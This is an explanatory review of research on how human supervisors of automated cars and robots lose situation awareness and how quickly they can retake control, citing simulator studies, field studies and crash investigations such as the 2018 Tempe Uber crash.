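# How quickly people can take over from automated vehicles and robots, and how passive supervision erodes their situation awareness

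## Being in the loop, out of it, and aware of the situation

Many automated vehicles and mobile robots work under human supervision. Software steers and sets the speed, and a person in the driver's seat or at a remote desk takes control when the software cannot handle a situation. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined this arrangement since the 1970s, first with pilots and later with drivers. They worry that a person who has only been watching may respond later than one who was already in control, and may respond badly.

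Merat and Jamson (2009), in *Is drivers’ situation awareness influenced by a highly automated driving scenario?*, staged a hard-braking event in a driving simulator. The driver's automated car travelled at 40 mph, two seconds (about 36 metres) behind another car. A third car pulled out of a side road on the left, just in front of the lead car, and the lead car braked at 6 metres per second squared. The third car came into view about three seconds before the lead car braked, so an alert driver could anticipate the braking. The automation could brake at no more than 0.25 g, about 2.5 metres per second squared, so the driver had to intervene.

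When another car edges out of a junction, someone driving manually can respond just by lifting off the accelerator, because her foot is already on it and she has been adjusting the gap all along. A driver supervising partial automation sees the same car if he is looking, but he must then judge whether his own car can handle the situation and move his foot to the brake if it can't. A driver reading a novel under conditional automation first needs a signal to put the book down. She must then look up, find out what is wrong, take hold of the controls and choose between braking and steering. Before a remote operator supervising several cars can advise one (remote assistance) or drive it himself (remote driving), he must learn which car is in trouble, bring up its cameras and make sense of a street he may never have seen.

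"Partial" and "conditional" automation are Levels 2 and 3 on the scale of the standards body SAE International. According to *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a Level 2 driver must monitor the road and be ready to intervene immediately, while a Level 3 driver may do something else because the automation monitors the road and alerts her when she needs to take over.

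Merat and Jamson in effect compared the first two of these people. Their 39 participants drove manually on one stretch and supervised the automation on another. Across three events of this kind, they braked about 1.5 seconds later when the automation was driving.

### What automation removes from the control loop

The term "loop" comes from control engineering. A controller senses the state of a system, decides what to change, acts, and then senses the result. A driver keeping a car in its lane does this continuously. He looks far up the road for bends and close by for his position in the lane, turns the wheel slightly, feels the car respond, and corrects.

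Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, describe driving as several such loops, one inside another. The innermost covers steering and speed, over fractions of a second. The next covers manoeuvres such as changing lanes or crossing a junction, which take seconds to minutes, and the outermost covers the choice of route. The loops depend on each other. For example, a small change of speed now alters which hazards the driver meets at the next junction.

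When automation takes over the innermost loop, the person can still see the road but no longer sees and feels the results of their own steering and braking. Those actions give a driver information through the hands and feet as well as the eyes, and each correction involves a small prediction of what the car and the traffic around it will do next. Someone who is only watching can make the same predictions, but the task doesn't require it.

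Early evidence that being out of the loop impairs performance came from aviation. Merat and colleagues cite experiments by Wickens and Kessel, from 1979 onwards, in which pilots outside the manual control loop were slower to detect changes in how the aircraft responded, and recovered less well, than those who had kept flying by hand. These findings apply only loosely to cars. Merat and Jamson point out that a driver has to watch the road almost constantly, whereas a pilot needs to look outside mainly at take-off, at landing and in emergencies.

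Researchers long used "out of the loop" in two senses. For some it meant hands off the wheel, and for others it meant a mind that was elsewhere. Merat and colleagues, a working group of academics, car makers and government researchers from Europe, North America and Japan, found that even they disagreed about what the loop was. The definitions they settled on combine physical control with monitoring:

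- In the loop: in physical control of the vehicle and monitoring the driving situation.
- On the loop: not in physical control, but monitoring the driving situation.
- Out of the loop: not monitoring the driving situation, whether or not the person has physical control.

The term "out of the loop" covers both physical and mental disengagement, so a daydreaming driver with both hands on the wheel qualifies. For people who supervise machines, the case that matters is someone who is neither controlling the machine nor following events well enough to take over immediately.

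Merat and colleagues count a person as monitoring only if he understands how the situation will develop, so looking at the road is not enough. The situation also includes the automation, so a driver who has not noticed that the steering assistance has switched off is not monitoring, however closely he watches the traffic. In the side-road event, the manual driver is in the loop, the watcher is on the loop if he is really following the traffic, and the reader is out of the loop, as the manufacturer allows him to be. The man in the office is on the loop for the car whose cameras he is studying, and probably out of the loop for the other cars.

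These categories reflect a consensus among experts, and Merat and colleagues treat them as regions of a continuum. For instance, a system that steers while feeding force back through the wheel keeps the driver partly in the steering loop. A deeper problem is how to measure whether a driver is out of the loop. The researchers wanted to keep being out of the loop separate from its consequences, yet one of their tests is whether the driver responds worse to an impending collision than a manual driver would. Used alone, that test would make it true by definition that being out of the loop harms the response. Researchers therefore need an independent measure of what the person knows, and they use situation awareness for this purpose.

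### Three levels of situation awareness

The standard account comes from Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. On her definition a person perceives the elements of a scene, comprehends what they mean and projects what they will do in the near future. The side-road event has an example of each:

- Level 1, perception: there is a car at the mouth of the side road, and another about 36 metres ahead.
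- Level 2, comprehension: the car in the side road is not waiting, and it is moving into the lead car's path.
- Level 3, projection: the lead car will brake within a few seconds, and the gap to it will shrink fast.

(These levels have nothing to do with the SAE levels of automation, although both run through the same literature.)

Part of this knowledge is scene geometry, meaning where the relevant objects are, how far away they are, and how they move relative to one's own machine. It spans Endsley's levels, since position and distance belong to perception, while relative motion makes projection possible. Suppose a driver at 28 metres per second (about 63 mph) looks up and sees a car 30 metres ahead in her lane. At a single glance, the car could look the same whether it is moving or standing still. She will reach it in 12 seconds if it is travelling 2.5 metres per second slower than she is,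 but in just over one second if it is standing still.

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2016) showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane motorway with four or six other cars around the viewer's own. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a plan view of the road and marked whether each was going faster or slower than their own. From these answers, the experimenters could compute errors in the number, position and speed of the cars.

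*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 systematic reviews, all of which used Endsley's three levels, but it also quotes the complaint that situation awareness is "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". A more specific objection is that the levels do not run in order. A driver who expects cars to emerge from side roads looks at side roads, so projection guides perception as much as it follows from it. This objection seems right, and it suggests that passive supervisors can lose track of a situation because they stop predicting and so no longer know where to look. The three levels are still a useful list of what a person must know before taking control, as long as they are not read as a sequence of mental steps.

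### Asking people what they know

Merat and Jamson inferred awareness from how soon their drivers braked, but late braking can have other causes. The drivers had their feet off the pedals and knew that an alarm would sound if the car could not cope. Merat and Jamson themselves suggest that excessive trust in the system may have played a part. Moens and colleagues reject performance as a measure of awareness for these reasons, and *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* contains the same warning.

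The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) measures awareness more directly. The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks the participant about the scene. In the side-road event, the questions might be where the nearest car behind was, whether the gap ahead was closing, and which vehicle would have to brake next. The experimenter scores the answers against what was really there, or against those of experts with full knowledge of the scene.

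One objection to SAGAT is that it tests memory. Because the screens are blank, a driver who was coping well by glancing at the mirror when she needed to could score badly, while one with a good memory could score well. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this criticism, along with the complaint that SAGAT samples awareness at only a few moments when awareness changes continuously. They reply that SAGAT scores correlate with task performance, which would not be expected if the test measured only recall.

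Moens and colleagues report further evidence from a meta-analysis by Endsley, who also devised SAGAT. Across 152 studies, SAGAT detected a difference between conditions in 85.5 per cent of the cases where theory predicted one, and in 94 per cent across the 64 studies that applied the method as intended. The main rival technique, which questions people while the task keeps running, did so in 64 per cent of cases. These percentages show that SAGAT responds to some difference between conditions, but they are weaker evidence of what it measures, and interpreting them this way depends on the predicted differences being real. Because Endsley both devised the method and carried out the meta-analysis, independent confirmation would be useful.

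SAGAT scores showed no relationship with people's working memory, which is the most direct evidence against the memory objection. The finding is somewhat at odds with the theory, however, because Endsley's 1995 paper names working memory as one of the critical limits on situation awareness. Perhaps experienced operators hold familiar kinds of scenes in long-term memory and need little working memory to recall them. There is also little evidence that SAGAT gives consistent results when repeated.

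SAGAT looks like the best instrument available, and Moens and colleagues recommend it as current best practice. The awareness it measures is also linked to performance. Across the 87 studies in *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), people with better awareness did their tasks better, to a moderate degree. But SAGAT requires freezing the task, which researchers can't do on a real motorway. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Endsley, gives the need for freezes as the reason SAGAT is of limited use in real-world settings. Most of what researchers have learned about drivers' awareness with SAGAT therefore comes from simulators.

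### The takeover as a timeline

A takeover request is a signal from the automation that a person must resume control. Zhang and colleagues divide the driver's response into stages: perceiving the signal, processing it, deciding what to do, returning hands and feet to the controls, and steering or braking. The timeline below shows the visible stages for the woman with the novel, if the car issues the request seven seconds before it would hit an obstacle. The first three times are averages from a simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013), as Lu and colleagues report them. No time is marked for the first control input because averages range from under 1 second to almost 20 across experiments.

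```
0 s   0.5 s     1.5 s          3 s      ?                       7 s
|-----|---------|--------------|--------|-----------------------|
call  eyes up   hands on       mirrors  first input             limit
                wheel          checked
|<----------- takeover time ----------->|--- takeover quality --->
|<------------------------ time budget ------------------------>|
```

The time budget runs from the request to the collision or to the point where the automation can no longer drive, for example because the lane markings end. Takeover time is the part of the budget that passes before the person first steers or brakes. The man watching partial automation may get no request, in which case both periods start when the car appears at the junction. The supervisor in the office also has to find the right car first.

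Takeover quality is how safe and stable a person's control is after they take over. Researchers judge it by how hard the driver brakes or swerves and by how close the car comes to a collision. A quick takeover is not always a good one, because a driver can grab the wheel when an alarm sounds, before knowing what it is for.

*Coming Back into the Loop* (Louw, Markkula and colleagues, 2017) reports that drivers' slowness to resume manual control did not predict a crash, but a late start to avoiding the car ahead did. In the study, 75 drivers rode in a simulated automated car, and light or heavy artificial fog hid the road from some of them. The fog then lifted, an alert told the drivers to check the road, and in some cases the car ahead braked hard three seconds later. Drivers who had seen less of the road took longer to resume manual control but were no later in starting to avoid the car ahead.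 In the runs that ended in a collision, drivers had begun to avoid the other car only when, at the current closing speed, they were about 3.3 seconds or less from hitting it.

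## How situation awareness fades while a person only watches

Louw and colleagues used artificial fog to hide the road from drivers all at once. In ordinary use, a supervisor loses track of the scene less visibly and at several speeds. Her memory of the traffic goes out of date within seconds of looking away, and her monitoring weakens over minutes, even when she keeps trying. Over weeks or longer, she learns what to expect from the automation and may lose practice at driving. Researchers often call all of these "loss of situation awareness", which makes their results look more contradictory than they are. For example, a ten-minute experiment can't detect a habit that takes a month to form.

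### Seconds: the remembered scene goes out of date

Suppose a driver sees a car 30 metres ahead in her lane, travelling 2.5 metres per second slower than she is, and then looks down at her phone for 10 seconds. If neither car changes speed, the gap shrinks by 25 metres (2.5 × 10) while she still remembers it as 30 metres. The other car is then 5 metres ahead of her, two seconds from a collision.

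Automation that keeps a set distance from the car ahead would normally prevent this, but it does not update her knowledge of the next lane. A car 25 metres behind her in that lane, gaining at 2.5 metres per second, draws level with her during the same 10 seconds. If she has to swerve when she looks up, she may steer towards a gap that the other car now fills.

She can do better if she remembers how the other car was moving as well as where it was, and updates her estimate of its position while she looks away. Her error then depends on how well she judged the relative speed and on whether the other driver changes speed or direction. If she misjudges the relative speed by *v*, she misplaces the car by *v* × *t* after *t* seconds. If the other car starts to brake at a rate *a* just as she looks away, she misplaces it by ½*at*².

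| Time looking away | Error if she remembers only the position | Error if she projects the motion but misjudges relative speed by 1 m/s | Error if she projects correctly but the other car starts braking at 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2.5 m | 1 m | 0.5 m |
| 2 s | 5 m | 2 m | 2 m |
| 5 s | 12.5 m | 5 m | 12.5 m |
| 10 s | 25 m | 10 m | 50 m |

When a vehicle brakes unexpectedly, the error in its projected position grows with the square of the time, so a projection that is nearly right after two seconds can be useless after ten.

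All of this is calculated from how far traffic moves, not from measurements of how fast people forget. There appears to be no published curve showing how a driver's memory of the surrounding cars decays while she looks away. The nearest thing is a theory about pilots in Adams and Pew's *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, which describes maintaining awareness as a constructive process that competes with the task in hand for mental resources. If they are right, a driver who looks down to type a message updates her picture of the traffic less well than one who looks down and thinks about the road. The theory is plausible, but it doesn't include a rate at which awareness fades.

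Ten seconds is a realistic length for a distraction. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) filmed 29 drivers who each borrowed a Volvo with partial automation for four weeks. In the last two weeks, when the automation was on, an average spell of eating, using a phone or similar activity lasted between 16 and 20 seconds in all three groups of drivers. Drivers can glance up during such a spell, so each look away from the road may be shorter.

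### Minutes: monitoring weakens

A supervisor who never looks away can still get worse at noticing things. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could keep watch effectively. In his clock test, a pointer moved one step around a blank dial every second. About a dozen times in each half-hour it made a double step, and observers had to press a key when they saw one. They missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and around a quarter in each half-hour after that.

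Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. According to *Underload on the Road*, most of it happens in the first 15 minutes of a task, and performance levels off over the next 30 to 90 minutes. A supervisor two hours into a shift therefore does not necessarily perform much worse than one who started 30 minutes ago.

Observers can miss a double step because they have become worse at telling it from a single one or because they are less ready to press the key. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues pooled earlier vigilance experiments and found that observers did become worse at discriminating. Thomson, Besner and Smilek objected in 2016 that observers in these tasks make very few false alarms, and that the standard calculation can then show a loss of discrimination when only readiness to respond has changed. The dispute matters for drivers because training or incentives might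 make them readier to brake on weak evidence, but would do less for a driver who can no longer tell a hazard from normal traffic.

The decrement has two main, opposing explanations. The underload account, described in *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, is that too little work leaves a person under-aroused. The resource-depletion account is that watching for a rare event is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than the person can restore them. The first account implies that the supervisor needs more to do, and the second that she needs rest.

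Studies disagree about whether automation reduces drivers' workload. De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) reviewed the experiments available at the time in *Effects of Adaptive Cruise Control and Highly Automated Driving on Workload and Situation Awareness*. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, drivers rated their workload at about 44 when driving manually and 23 when the car steered and controlled its own speed, which is consistent with underload. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* reports that on real roads, workload was higher under partial automation than without it. The study measured workload with the Detection Response Task, in which a driver responds to a recurring signal and slower responses indicate higher workload. Both may be right about different drivers, since supervising the car conscientiously is demanding,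 but drivers who leave everything to the car have almost nothing to do.

Other researchers focus on where attention goes when it leaves the road. When a driver's mind wanders, her thoughts drift to something unrelated, such as a conversation or the day's shopping, though her eyes may stay on the traffic. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists a weakening hold on the task's goal among the causes of the vigilance decrement, along with long watches, dull tasks and rare events. It also describes people in this state as vulnerable to distraction and drowsiness. This makes the decrement hard to isolate on the road, because a driver whose monitoring is weakening often picks up a phone, and an observer then records distraction.

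Passive fatigue is tiredness from having too little to do. In *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving* (2013), Saxby, Matthews and colleagues produced it by fully automating a simulated car. They produced active fatigue in other drivers by making them fight gusts of wind. Across two experiments, with 108 and 168 students, the drivers in the automated car became much less engaged with the task. In the second experiment, only passive fatigue slowed braking and steering in an emergency. The drivers who had fought the wind were distressed but still alert.

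#### Does a longer automated drive make things worse?

Cabrall (2019), in *Human Factors of Monitoring Driving Automation*, reviewed the vigilance tasks that driving researchers use and concluded that, for conventional driving, the field has no agreed definitions of the signal (the equivalent of Mackworth's double step), the background noise or the required response. In his view, supervising automation resembles the classic vigilance tasks more closely than ordinary driving does, because the important events are rare, the supervisor can't predict when or where they will occur and must respond quickly, and the watch is long and monotonous.

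Some experiments support the comparison. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) asked people in a simulated automated car to look out for hazards during a 40-minute drive. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and took longer to respond to those they did detect. Bourrelly and colleagues (2019) found that people responded more slowly when taking over after one hour of simulated automated driving than after ten minutes.

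Pipkorn (2020), in *The automation effect*, found no such effect on a test track. Her participants rode in a car that appeared to drive itself, though a hidden person controlled it. They did not have to supervise it. After a short or long automated drive, the car signalled them to take over shortly before a hazard came into view. Everyone took over and nobody crashed. Their driving was similar after the short and long automated drives and when they had driven manually throughout.

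This result is weaker evidence against a vigilance decrement than it looks. Both drives lasted less than 15 minutes, so even the long one ended before the early drop in Mackworth's curve would be complete. More importantly, the request alerted drivers before the hazard was visible, so they were already driving when they met it. In a separate experiment, Pipkorn had drivers supervise the automation and gave them no warning when the car ahead swerved to reveal an object in the lane. A third of them responded late or not at all and crashed, and keeping their hands on the wheel made no difference. Together, the experiments suggest that about ten minutes of automation does little harm if a timely signal ends it, and that the danger lies in events drivers have to detect themselves.

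Many real journeys don't last long enough for the classic vigilance decrement to develop fully. *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study of 47 vehicles, reports that partial automation was active for an average of 7.2 minutes in trips of 22.8 minutes. The laboratory findings on vigilance therefore apply better to long motorway journeys and to people who supervise machines for a whole shift than to the typical commute.

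### Why watching yields less understanding than acting

A vigilance decrement should affect perception first, so the person fails to notice something. But people who supervise automation can also notice everything on the display and still understand less of it than they would if they were making the decisions.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, demonstrated this loss of situation awareness with a car-navigation task on a computer. Participants chose between routes, and an expert system (a program that applies rules supplied by specialists) gave them one of five levels of help: none, recommending a route, acting once the participant agreed, acting unless the participant objected, or choosing and acting without them. The experimenters then made the system fail and measured how long participants took to decide unaided and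 what they knew about the situation.

Participants who had worked with full automation took longer to make decisions after it failed. Their comprehension of the situation (Level 2 on Endsley's scale) had fallen, but their perception of its elements (Level 1) had not. Comprehension fell less among participants who had kept some part in the decisions.

Participants knew the basic facts but had not worked out what those facts meant for the choice of route. If they had stopped looking at the screen, because of boredom or too much trust in the system, they should have known fewer of the facts as well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Choosing a route requires comparing the options and deciding which differences matter, and someone who only watches the choice being made can skip that work without noticing.

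A navigation puzzle allows time for thought, whereas a driver may have two seconds. The late braking of the supervising drivers in Merat and Jamson's simulator offers some reason to think that the same thing happens at that speed. In the event with a car pulling out of a side road, nearly all the supervising drivers waited for the alarm. When the cause was a traffic light turning amber, 20 of the 39 did so. The light is a familiar cue with one obvious meaning, so perhaps it needed less active interpretation than the car in the side road. (Merat and Jamson suggest more simply that it was easier to spot.)

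In slides on automation and awareness, Endsley lists changed feedback as another cause of lost awareness. For example, a driver with his hands in his lap can't feel whether the steering assistance is on and has to read it from a display. Banks, Eriksson and colleagues, in *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, filmed 12 people driving a Tesla with Autopilot on public roads for about 40 minutes each. Four of them at some point believed the car was in one mode when it was in another. One driver was aware of the traffic and seemed at ease, but had lost track of what his own car was doing. For 15 seconds he missed a visual instruction to hold the wheel, then he was confused by the tone that followed, and he took the wheel only after the safety driver beside him told him to.

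More automation does not always reduce situation awareness, and its effects seem to depend on which part of the work the machine takes over. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, gave 30 people a simulated control task and automated different parts of it. People recovered worse from failures when the automation had been carrying out the actions for them. When it only selected among options, their awareness was higher and their workload lower than under other arrangements.

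### Weeks: what reliable automation teaches people to expect

Complacency is the habit of checking automation less than is necessary because it has been working well. It is a fairly natural response to experience rather than a fault of character. Suppose a car needs its driver to take over once in 5,000 automated miles, and a commuter lets it drive 50 miles a day. She will see one failure in about 100 days of commuting, and each of the other days teaches her that she could have read her messages without harm.

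Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced complacency in the laboratory within a few sessions. Their participants controlled a moving target and managed fuel while an automated system checked for engine faults. Participants whose system had constant reliability caught about 33 per cent of the faults it missed, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability caught about 82 per cent. The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task. This suggests that complacency is largely a decision about where to direct attention when other tasks compete for it, and that a driver with a phone is more prone to it than a driver without one.

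Expectations can also change quickly. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, gave 96 drivers training that matched, overstated or understated what their car's steering system could do. On public roads, drivers whose training had raised their expectations were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, whatever the car's real capability. Midway through a later session on a test track, each driver's car unexpectedly began to leave its lane or a slow vehicle suddenly appeared in front of it. After that, drivers in every group kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more.

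The surprise did not significantly change how much drivers said they trusted the system, so trust questionnaires may be a poor guide to how people will monitor. The training also did not change how quickly drivers responded to the surprise. Raised expectations clearly affected what drivers did beforehand, but this experiment did not show that they made the emergency worse. The experiment lasted about four hours, so it could not test whether one surprise still has any effect a month later.

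#### Field studies of partial automation

The clearest evidence of change over weeks comes from the Volvo study by Reagan and colleagues from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They measured how much time drivers spent on activities that need both eyes and hands. The drivers were in three groups, which drove the cars at different times, between software updates to Pilot Assist, the cars' partial automation.

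| Group | Pilot Assist on: weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist on: weeks 3–4 | Manual: weeks 1–2 | Manual: weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% | 1.0 |
| B | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% | 0.6 |
| C | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% | 7.9 |

In groups A and B, drivers were at first more careful with the automation on than when driving themselves, but within a month they were less careful with it on. This looks like complacency developing over weeks. However, the 24.7 per cent figure comes from 0.6 hours of driving, or about nine minutes of distraction spread over ten people, and the rise in group A was not statistically significant for all activities combined. Group C showed no learning period. Its drivers used the automation far more, and their training had emphasised its benefits, so they may have relaxed within days or been relaxed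 from the start.

*Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) draws on four datasets from ordinary driving. Drivers did things other than driving more often, and for a larger share of the time, when partial automation was on than when it was available but off. This adds broader support for the idea that automation draws attention away from driving.

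Comparing driving with the automation on and off can mislead, because drivers choose when to switch it on and tend to choose easy stretches of road, where they might have picked up the phone anyway. To address this in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (2023), Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues lent cars to 30 commuters for six to eight weeks and told them not to use the automation on one day a week. Drivers did more secondary tasks and looked more tired with the automation on than when they had chosen to leave it off. The differences in fatigue and total secondary tasks disappeared when driving with the automation on was compared with driving on the days when it wasn't allowed, although drivers still listened to the radio more with it on. Drivers also used their phones more each week, with or without automation, so they seem to have been getting used to the car as much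 as to its automation.

This is the best-controlled of the field studies, and it weakens but doesn't eliminate the case that automation by itself causes distraction. Among drivers who received warnings from the automation for failing to hold the wheel or (in one make of car) to watch the road, the rate of warnings rose over the weeks. Selecting easy roads would not readily explain why Reagan and colleagues' first two groups were less distracted under automation in the first fortnight and more distracted in the second. Together, the two studies suggest that automation has a real effect, but a smaller and less uniform one than simple comparisons imply.

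Some drivers also learn to multitask while obeying the system's attention reminders, according to further research by the Insurance Institute described in Fleet Management Weekly's *Drivers Quickly Learn to Skirt Limits Set by Partial Automation Systems*. The Institute's president, David Harkey, said that if people learn from a car that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do exactly that.

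#### Loss of skill

Endsley's list of out-of-the-loop problems also includes loss of skill, which should take even longer. Nobody appears to have measured how quickly drivers lose skill. None of these field studies tested whether people drove worse by hand after weeks of automation. Most of the participants still drove manually for part of every trip, so a large loss would be surprising.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning had held up reasonably well despite little practice. They had more trouble with the thinking involved in manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. This fits Endsley and Kiris's result, as understanding suffered more than basic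 abilities.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to intervene if it made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly.

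The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. At a little over 40 mph, the car covered more than 90 metres while she was looking down. She had spent about a third of the journey looking towards the lower part of the centre console. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber had supervised its operators poorly and done too little to counter their complacency. Uber had recently cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and it rarely reviewed the video that would have shown operators looking away.

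The Tempe crash is a better example of complacency combined with an outdated picture of the scene than of failing vigilance, though researchers often cite it for the latter. Mackworth's observers were trying to see the double step and missed it, whereas the Tempe operator had stopped watching for long periods. The crash shows that paying someone to supervise is not enough to keep them watching, but a single case can't show how common the problem is.

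Crashes of consumer cars raise the same concern. WDBO's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel* covers an NTSB hearing on two crashes in 2024 in which Fords using BlueCruise hit stopped vehicles and killed three people. In San Antonio, the Ford was going nearly 75 mph. Investigators said its driver was looking for a charging station, and they found no evidence that he or the car tried to slow down or swerve. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said drivers using such systems are much more likely to look at their phones or the car's screens. In the other crash, in Philadelphia, prosecutors charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence, so that case is poor evidence about automation.

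### When supervisors stay aware

Supervising an automated car does not always erode situation awareness. In the review by De Winter and colleagues, drivers of automated cars could have better situation awareness than manual drivers if they were motivated or instructed to detect objects around them, because they used the attention freed from steering and speed control to look around. When they did something unrelated to driving instead, their awareness was worse than that of manual drivers. Drivers had ample opportunity for such activities in highly automated cars, where they completed about 2.6 times as many tasks on an in-vehicle display as manual drivers did.

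The higher workload that the AAA Foundation measured under partial automation may reflect the same extra effort. Its researchers suggest that drivers may pay more attention to their surroundings under partial automation than when driving manually. But drivers may also respond slowly to a test signal because they are working out what the car is about to do, so the measurement does not show that they know more about the traffic. Six to eight weeks of practice also changed the result, and the change depended on the type of road.

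Several field studies found no change over time. Stapel, Happee and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions*, followed ten drivers through a month of manual driving and two months with automation. The amount the drivers moved their heads did not change as they gained experience, but head movement is a crude measure. The researchers had tried to use it to classify where drivers were looking, and gave up because the results were not accurate enough. They also describe an earlier four-week study of 120 drivers, who did secondary tasks for 60 per cent of the observed time with or without automation, and looked away from the road no more when it was on. The null result from that study deserves more weight because it had many more drivers.

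The most encouraging road data come from *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025). Over 14 months, 27 drivers covered 354,768 miles with a partial automation system switched on. The system monitored the drivers and issued escalating alerts when they stopped paying attention, and they were highly responsive to these alerts. They had far more exposure than the Volvo drivers, and their responses suggest that a car can prompt people to look up over a long period without them learning to ignore it. The study did not measure what drivers knew about the traffic when they looked up.

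The conflicting results make most sense if situation awareness depends less on how long supervisors watch than on what they do with the attention that automation frees. Instructions and motivation can direct that attention to the road during an experiment, but nobody has shown that they still do so after months of uneventful commuting, when drivers have good reason to think the car will handle the drive.

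## How quickly people first respond when they must take over

People supervising an automated vehicle may have to brake within seconds, whether they have been watching the traffic or reading messages. To measure how late they brake, researchers first need to know how quickly people brake when they are already driving.

### Drivers who are already in control

The most cited figures come from Marc Green's 2000 review, as summarised in *A farewell to brake reaction times?* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016). Green estimated that drivers brake 0.70 to 0.75 seconds after a signal they fully expect, about 1.25 seconds after an unexpected but common signal, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and about 1.5 seconds after a surprise, such as an object moving suddenly into their path.

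That same year, Heikki Summala objected that Green had paid too little attention to urgency. He argued that on real roads, even drivers who haven't been alerted take 1.0 to 1.3 seconds on average to brake when they are about four seconds from hitting an obstacle. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* gives a similar average, about 1.1 seconds, for drivers who met an unexpected object on closed and open roads.

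Markkula and colleagues suggest that the problem is the point from which researchers measure response time. They analysed recordings of 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes, and found that drivers typically began braking less than a second after the situation reached a certain level of urgency, and sooner when it was more urgent. They measured urgency by looming, which is how fast the image of the vehicle ahead grows on the driver's retina relative to the image's size.

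A car of width *w* at distance *d* fills an angle of about *w*/*d*. If the gap closes at speed *v*, that angle grows at *wv*/*d*². Its proportional growth rate is therefore *v*/*d*, which is one divided by the time to collision. In Merat and Jamson's side-road event, the lead car braked at 6 metres per second squared from 36 metres ahead. If the driver behind does nothing, the lead car's image is growing by about 9 per cent per second after half a second, 18 per cent after one second and 50 per cent after two. Suppose she brakes half a second after the growth reaches 20 per cent per second (a threshold chosen only for illustration). Her reaction time measured from the brake lights is then about 1.6 seconds, of which about 1.1 seconds passed before the growth reached the threshold.

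A person driving manually takes roughly 1 to 1.5 seconds to respond to an emergency, depending on how urgent the event is and what the researcher counts as its start. Measured takeover times depend on the same two factors.

### The same emergency with and without automation

Because of this, we can learn little about automation by comparing Green's 1.25 seconds with an average takeover time from another experiment. It is fairer to compare manual drivers and supervisors in the same event, as Merat and Jamson did when they found a delay of about 1.5 seconds.

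Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, ran a similar comparison with drivers who did not have to watch the road. BMW employees rode in a motion simulator at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while doing a demanding visual search task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. The experimenters told them the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it asked them to take over. After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved into the middle lane and revealed two crashed vehicles. At the same moment, a tone and an icon told the driver to take over. Some drivers had five seconds before they would hit the wreck, and the others had seven. A separate group drove the same route by hand and met the same wreck, but heard no tone.

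With five seconds available, drivers coming out of automation first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27 seconds. Manual drivers first braked or steered after 1.23 seconds. Automation therefore delayed the first response by about 0.8 to 1.0 seconds, and a car at 120 km/h covers about 33 metres in one second. A warning tone would probably have made the manual drivers faster, so the comparison may understate the delay.

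The manual average of 1.23 seconds, however, comes from only four drivers. Five people in that group gave usable data, but one of them changed lanes 3.7 seconds before the wreck was visible, by accident or because he or she had somehow seen it early. Including this person lowers the average to 0.24 seconds. The exact size of the difference is therefore unreliable, but its direction is believable because Merat and Jamson found the same one with a larger sample and a different event.

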